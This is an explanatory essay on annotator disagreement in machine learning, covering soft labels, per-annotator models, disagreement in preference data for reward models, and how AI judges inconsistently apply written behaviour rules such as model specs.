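| Model's prediction | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
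|---|---|---|
| 60% sarcastic | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 99% sarcastic | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty about a review its readers disagreed about. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts exactly 60%. Software that accepts only one label per item can get the same effect by drawing one of the five votes at random on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this random drawing has the same average objective as training on the soft label.

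*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on sentence inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft labels raised accuracy on inference from 51.8% to 55.3% but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two. They also brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on all three tasks. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in this closeness, but the improvements calculated from its results are 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for inference, which average about 20%. Some improvement was to be expected, since only the soft-label models had trained on the vote shares.

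Collecting new votes can improve a model by correcting old labels, so it helps to measure that gain separately from the gain from using the full spread of votes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) first replaced the original labels of ambiguous images with a new majority vote, then replaced that vote with the full spread. The second step alone added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy.

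However, a soft label from five people is a rough estimate. Three votes out of five, or 60%, is compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of all readers hearing sarcasm. Some votes may also be mistakes. If Eve clicked the wrong button, the correct figure for these five would be 80%.

**Modelling the individual annotators** preserves who gave each label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built models that process each text once and then predict each annotator's label separately. Such a model could learn that Dev rarely labels a text sarcastic and that Cara often does. On seven tasks involving hate speech and emotion, these models predicted the majority label as well as or better than models trained on it directly. The spread of their predictions also matched human disagreement better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did, so a moderation system could use it to select posts for human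 review.

The model needs enough labels from each person to learn their habits. In one emotion dataset that Belay and colleagues describe, the number of items each annotator labelled ranged from three to 4,800. Modelling everyone also takes a lot of resources in large projects, and one hate speech dataset had more than 8,000 annotators.

Belay and colleagues reduce the cost by grouping annotators who usually agree and modelling each group. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this predicted labels better than training on the majority vote or modelling individuals. But they scored the models against majority labels, so the results don't show that the models preserved minority views. The majority also decides the label within each group. If Cara usually agrees with Dev and Eve, the three would form a group, and Dev and Eve's two votes for "sincere" would override her vote for "sarcastic".

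Models of annotators leave out other causes of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens find that researchers have paid too little attention to modelling disagreement that comes from the text or the task. A model may correctly predict that Dev will say no without representing that nobody told him whether teasing counts.

### Can models predict how people will split?

If models could predict the spread of human answers, projects would need fewer annotators. The 2025 competition on learning from disagreement tested how well systems predicted both individual labels and the overall spread. On the sarcasm data, the winning system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. Irony was harder to predict, and the winner got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common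 label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that no other system was significantly better than that guess.

The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's answer, then combined these predictions to estimate the spread of answers. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which gave a language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other items. This method works only for annotators whose earlier labels are available. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well any system would predict new annotators' answers.

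In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave language models no such examples of individual annotators and asked them to estimate what share of people would give a particular label, for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On items that strongly divided people, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In most of the cases that the researchers read, the reasoning models predicted labels as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the chat models usually improved when asked to reason step by step.

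Much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels often did better. On random samples from four of the five datasets, the better of the two small models was best at predicting which items would divide people. On the fifth, which covered preferences between chatbot answers, its predictions barely correlated with human disagreement (0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model).

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similar gap with newer models. They asked four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The variation in a model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the variation in people's answers. A small model trained on human labels for the same task reached 0.47.

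These results may understate what language models can do. Inoshita and colleagues used fairly small models and inferred the spread from repeated answers, whereas Ni and colleagues found that asking directly for the share of people almost always worked better. Models' uncertainty does seem to reflect some of the difficulty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about legal questions on which three human annotators agreed less. But detecting that a question is hard is easier than predicting whether people will split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. Newer models are not necessarily better at this. He and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently agree with human ratings of software text more closely than the models in the original studies had.

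### One enforceable label or the full spread

Researchers who want a single label base their case on the decisions people have to make. A moderator must either remove a post or leave it up, and a prediction that 60% of readers would find it hateful doesn't determine which to do. Users also need to know the rule beforehand and be able to appeal to it. Chen and Zhang accept that preserving uncertainty can produce better models, but argue that decisions often require people to reduce it.

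Those who want to preserve the spread of labels reply that a single label hides a choice. Singh and colleagues argue that a model that reports 60% confidence on a divided item is more useful than one that wrongly reports 100%. They regard the spread as the correct answer when annotators legitimately disagree, rather than as a noisy estimate of a single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues support clear rules but warn that forcing every unclear text into one category may increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

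The claim that the spread of labels is the correct answer depends heavily on the disagreement being legitimate. If workers had no definition of sarcasm, a 60 to 40 split may combine answers to two different questions. Once the project decides whether teasing counts, the split might become 95 to 5. The original soft label would then have reflected a gap in the instructions rather than real ambiguity in the review. So it makes sense to clarify the task and correct mistakes before training a model on the remaining spread.

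After that, the choice depends on the use.

| Use | Suitable record |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a published content rule | One label under that rule, with human review of divided cases |
| Testing whether a model recognises what authors meant | The author's own label |
| Predicting how an audience will hear a remark | A soft label from that audience |
| Predicting how particular people will respond | Individual labels |
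| Estimating how common sarcasm is | A range that allows for ambiguous items |

Nakamura and colleagues give a method for estimating how common a label is when some items could reasonably go either way. Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews are clear, 25 of those are sarcastic, and the other 20 are unclear. If none of the 20 counts as sarcastic, the sarcastic share is 25%, and if all of them do, it is 45%. The estimate should therefore be a range of 25% to 45%. A project that labelled all unclear reviews "not sarcastic" would report 25%, which would look more precise only because of the labelling rule.

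A project that stores the individual votes can calculate a majority label or a soft label whenever it needs one, but nobody can recover the votes from a majority label. Storing votes that annotators have already cast costs very little. Collecting more is expensive, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets don't have several labels per item. They blame this partly on habit, since training methods that use only one label give projects little reason to collect more.

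## What this means for preference data used to train AI

Developers of AI assistants also use annotators. An annotator reads a user's prompt and two responses, usually both written by AI models, and picks the better one. These choices are called preference data. Developers use many of them to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. The annotators' choices therefore influence the assistant's answers even to prompts that no annotator saw.

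*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Some annotators will prefer the thorough answer and others the short one. Neither group is mistaken, but the reward model still has to score both responses.

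### From votes to scores

Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If a share *p* of annotators prefers A, the gap that reproduces this share is

score of A − score of B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

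| Annotators who prefer A | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | No finite gap is large enough |

Suppose three of five annotators prefer the short answer about necklaces. If the reward model trains on all five votes, its penalty is lowest when it scores that answer 0.41 higher than the other, because that gap corresponds to a predicted preference of 60%, matching the soft label. If it trains only on the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if all five annotators had preferred the short answer.

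In practice, the gap doesn't grow forever, because the reward model has to score similar pairs in similar ways. If a dataset has many pairs like this one, where 60% of all possible annotators would prefer the short answer, and five annotators vote on each, the short answer wins the majority in 68% of the pairs. A model that can't tell the pairs apart then learns a gap of 0.77, almost twice the correct one. With 25 annotators per pair, the short answer wins 85% of the time and the gap rises to about 1.7. Collecting more votes therefore makes the exaggeration worse if only the winner is kept.

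Correcting the gaps would not change the preference of an assistant trained only to maximise its score, which would favour the short answer whether the gap was 0.41 or 4. The size of the gap matters when training weighs this preference against something else, such as staying close to the assistant's earlier behaviour. Correct gaps would also help a developer who wanted to find the disputed pairs and treat them differently.

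### How often annotators disagree about responses

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously published only combined labels.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What annotators did | Chose the better response, or a tie, and said whether it was slightly or significantly better | Scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness |
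| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them chose a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators may be less divided than the 39% suggests. If each of four annotators independently picked the less popular response 10% of the time, 34% of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. The last row is better evidence of serious division because it includes only pairs where one annotator found A significantly better and another found B significantly better.

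The first public release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 samples and left out samples on which annotators strongly disagreed. Anyone who trained a reward model on that release used data in which annotators seemed to agree more than they actually did.

### What the annotators disagreed about

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreements. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%. The last two columns below are inferences from research on sarcasm and similar tasks, not results of experiments on these pairs.

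| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Closest cause in sarcasm labelling | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste, or an unclear definition of "better" | Guidelines |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | Taste, or an unclear definition of "better" | Guidelines |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Missing context or a double reading | Asking the person who wrote the prompt |
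| Literary taste | 14% | 22% | Taste | Probably nothing |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Missing context | Knowing the user's background |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Values | Guidelines that overrule some annotators |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Lack of expertise | Checking whether the task was possible |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Values | Guidelines that overrule some annotators |
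| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Taste or values | Guidelines |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Overlooked cue or lack of expertise | Checking or discussion |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a rule could probably resolve much of that disagreement. Detailed guidelines worked well for disputed hate speech, and "prefer the shorter of two equally informative answers" is easier to apply than most definitions of hate. But the assistant would then learn the developer's taste in length, and the developer would have overruled people who like thorough answers without consulting them.

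Underspecified prompts are more like the tweet about the "5 grand". One user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One response introduced itself as a server and described its qualities, while the other imitated a command line. The user presumably knew which they wanted, but the annotators had to guess, because most of the prompts came from other people's real conversations with AI systems. Letting users judge the responses to their own prompts would remove the guesswork.

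Discussion should work best on disagreements caused by errors. One response to a prompt for an algorithm from number theory gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't answer the question. An annotator who knows this can explain it to the others, much as a wrong majority corrected its answer after hearing one good argument in the experiments on sentences.

"Errors" here means mistakes in the responses. The list has no category for annotators who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, so we can't tell from it how many disputes began that way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. But as with the linguist who classified offensive tweets, they could easily mistake a wrong click on the necklace pair for a preference about length. The percentages also describe only disputed pairs. Responses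 often differ in length, so length can explain the disagreements only if it differs less often in pairs where annotators agree.

Sarcasm studies can suggest remedies for preference data but can't show how well they would work. The writer's intent can settle a dispute about sarcasm. Another of the disputed preference pairs was two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and no such fact decides which is better. The main experiment also used only yes-or-no questions, whereas one response can be better than another in some ways and worse in others.

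Discussion between annotators can also distort preference data in a way that it doesn't distort factual labels. Suppose a developer wants to know what users like, and two annotators talk until both choose the short answer about necklaces. The label now looks more certain, but just as many users still prefer the long answer.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from a small language model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a reward model would give the responses in a disputed pair similar scores. They trained one model to predict the average rating, from 1 to 5, that annotators gave a HelpSteer2 response.

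| Pairs | Average gap between predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Annotators had significant preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The paper describes the gaps on disputed pairs as similar to those on agreed ones. That slightly overstates the similarity for this model, whose gap of 1.22 on disputed pairs is halfway between its gap for agreed preferences and its gap for ties. The more worrying result is that the gap was larger for the pairs that divided people most sharply than for disputed pairs in general.

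Training the Bradley-Terry models on every vote instead of the majority label did not fix this. The models became less confident overall, even on pairs where people agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability they gave the winning response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. They became no better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, as measured by AUROC.

AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the sarcasm models, is here the chance that the model ranks a random strongly disputed pair as more likely to be disputed than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of a dispute.

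| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, a large existing model | 0.400 | not tested |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the share of each rating | not tested | 0.648 |

The last two models are the researchers' own. The first models a response's reward as a bell curve, predicts the curve's centre and width, and picks out pairs of responses whose curves are wide and have centres close together. The second predicts what share of annotators would give the response each rating from 1 to 5, then multiplies the share of ones by the share of fives. The product is 0 if everybody gives a response 3, and 0.25 if half give it 1 and half give it 5. The average is 3 in both cases, so a single score can't distinguish the two responses.

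In each dataset, the best new model had an AUROC 0.16 higher than the best Bradley-Terry model. The new models lost little or no accuracy in picking the annotators' preferred response. All except the last matched the ordinary models (about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2), and the last reached 66% on HelpSteer2. Still, a model with an AUROC of 0.648 puts a disputed pair and an agreed one in the wrong order about a third of the time. A developer who removed every pair it flagged would throw away many on which people agree.

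Nemotron scored 0.400, and a score below 0.5 means that disputed pairs tended to have larger gaps than agreed ones. If the researchers had treated a large gap as the sign of a dispute, Nemotron would have scored 0.600, close to the 0.615 of the model built to detect disputes. Perhaps Nemotron strongly favours features, such as length, that also divide people. Researchers would have to test the reversed rule on new data, because choosing the direction after seeing the result can make a model look better than it is.

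*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a model that predicts a probability for each of several ratings. It argues that such a model can represent disagreement by giving high probability to two distant ratings. But the model is trained on pairs with one winner and one loser, which don't record how a panel divided. The main results are for accuracy, which was 2.9% to 7.4% higher than that of earlier reward models. The paper doesn't show that the predicted spreads match the spread of human opinion.

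AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people, also tend to pick a winner when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge did so on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

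An AI judge can penalise an assistant for following a policy of refusing some requests or asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues used their last reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, some assistants complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. For six others, an assistant asked the user what an unclear request meant, and the judge preferred a different response in five cases. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability.

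### Keeping only the clearest preferences

Other researchers remove disputed items because they regard much of the disagreement as noise. Xu and Jurgens describe a long line of methods, such as Dawid and Skene's, that also treat disagreement as noise. NUTMEG, a method from 2025, is a compromise that still estimates each annotator's competence but infers a separate label for each demographic group. This gives careless annotators less weight while preserving differences between groups.

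*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows what filtering can achieve when the annotators are experts. It tests whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

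Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the conversation. This is a better test than whether the partners agreed afterwards, because giving in to a partner doesn't bring a researcher's preferences closer to the other pair's.

| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
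|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Agreement by chance would be about 50%. The reported improvement from 53% to 68% combines the effects of discussion and of selecting confident answers. Among all preferences, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, and among confident ones it rose by nine points. The confident groups contain only 76 and 65 comparisons, so that rise could partly be luck. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that any benefit came from the conversation and not merely from having a second opinion.

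The final test used 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and there was a limit on how often a proposal could appear across pairs. Other experts agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, based on 85 of the pairs. A more conventional comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The best AI model matched 60% of the labels.

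The discussions also give better evidence about causes than reading the disputed items could, because the people who disagreed explained why. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- The researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations (23%).
- They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).
- One of them had misread the proposal (17%).
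- One did not know about relevant earlier work (9%).
- The text was confusing (6%), or it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it (5%).
- Other causes made up the rest.

About a quarter of the disagreements come from a misreading or from not knowing about an earlier paper, and a conversation can correct either. The first two causes account for 44%, and talking may not change them. In one discussion, one researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step, while the other found it unoriginal. They understood each other, but both kept their rankings.

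Filtering suits a test like this one, since it would be unfair to mark a model wrong on a question that splits experts evenly. But because of the filtering, the 77% describes only clear preferences about research proposals. It doesn't measure how often experts agree when the choice is close, or how often ordinary annotators agree about a chatbot's answers. The figure is also a measure of agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

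### Written rules and AI judges

Developers increasingly write down how an assistant should behave, as in OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. During training, an AI judge can pick whichever response follows the rules better, so the developer needs fewer human annotators. In principle this is prescriptive annotation, with a rule for every case, but the rules still leave choices to whoever applies them.

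*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three situations. In the first, at least one principle favours a response and none opposes it, so the principles determine the choice. In the second, principles conflict, as when the more helpful response is also riskier, and the annotator has to rank them. In the third, no principle favours either response, so the annotator can choose for reasons nobody wrote down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that if annotators keep favouring helpfulness in conflicts, helpfulness becomes the higher priority in practice, even if the official list doesn't rank it above the rest.

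AI judges given the same rules interpret them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges OpenAI's whole model spec and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. One judge rated 48% of the responses non-compliant, and the other two about 36%. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42.

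In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied it. One judge accepted the response because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because they considered leaving out established science inaccurate. Both had read the rule about being factual, which doesn't specify whether an omission breaks it. The researchers checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights. They had written the prompts to force trade-offs between values, so judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests.

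Judges can also disagree when applying a single rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution by having five AI judges apply them, one at a time, to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations.

They then had a language model rewrite five ambiguous rules. To measure the effect, they told one judge to interpret each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal practice, such as narrowly or broadly, and calculated the entropy of its answers.

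| Original rule (shortened) | Rewritten rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone torture or slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

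The first row shows why rewriting can work so well and how it can change a rule's meaning. A strict reader could say that a cake recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but nobody could say that it promotes torture. However, a response that describes slavery neutrally, without condemning it, might fail the first version and pass the second. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers acknowledge that meanings can shift and that more consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended. All 12 readings came from a single model, so the experiment doesn't show that different judges, or different people, would agree on how to read the new wording.

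Rewording a rule can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 rules for counselling conversations in several equivalent forms and gave them to six inexpensive AI models. Switching between two equivalent wordings changed a model's verdict in 11% to 15% of cases. The odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for rules with negations, conditions or exceptions as for plain positive ones.

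Under one Korean rule, the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". A model noted that the counsellor had summarised but still marked the rule as broken. This is a logical error rather than a different view of counselling, and plainer wording would probably prevent it. Han and Kim also ran a stronger model for comparison. It changed its verdict on negated rules in only 3.5% of cases with Korean rules and never with English ones, though it also had more room to reason. Han and Kim used no human labels, so their study measures only consistency.

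A clear rule can also go unenforced when it is presented with others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's spec, given one at a time or all together. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. An AI judge found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

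Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on a whole set of rules doesn't match its verdicts on the separate rules, counting the set as broken if any one rule is. Judges were inconsistent on 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise occurs because more separate checks create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation on 1% of single rules, at least one of 57 separate checks will go wrong in 44% of conversations, even if its verdict on the whole set is always right. The researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule. Judges' verdicts changed significantly on 65–79% of the rules, nearly always becoming more lenient when the judges saw the full set, and accumulated false alarms can't explain that change.

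Training one judge to match its verdicts on the whole set of rules to its verdicts on single rules cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to add priorities and exemptions also helped. Two revised sets made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and 4% inconsistent. The team trained the judge to be as strict with the whole set as with single rules, but notes that training it to judge single rules as it judges the whole set would be equally valid, so a developer has to decide which reading it wants.

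### Does low agreement make feedback unreliable?

Kappa can be low even when annotators mostly agree. In *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether AI responses complied with a written rule. Their kappas were low, which the paper attributes to nearly all the responses complying. The sarcasm table shows the same effect.

Rare labels, which can lower kappa, are a much weaker explanation for the low agreement in MultiPref. If the two responses appear in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" are about equally common. The weighted kappa of 0.268 therefore means that one annotator's preference is a poor guide to another's. The experts in *TASTE* agreed even less before any discussion or filtering. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people also contradict themselves. Anyone who needs each label to be right has good reason to distrust such data.

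A reward model can tolerate some wrong labels because it learns from thousands of them. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the share in a sample of 1,000 votes will usually be within about three percentage points of 60%, however often two annotators disagree. The votes are therefore good evidence about the population the annotators came from, though poor evidence about any one person. This supports the view that disagreement is information, provided that the votes express preferences and the developer keeps the percentages, not just the majority choice.

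However, more votes don't correct a mistake that most annotators share. If they miss a false claim because the response sounds confident, a reward model trained on their votes rewards the assistant for sounding confident. A developer who filters out disputed pairs might even discard the vote of the one annotator who looked up the claim.

A developer can separate lasting preferences from mistakes and indecision by giving a few hundred disputed pairs back to the same annotators some weeks later, along with a fact-check of each response. If the annotators still prefer opposite responses, a single score will misrepresent some of them, no matter how many votes it is based on.
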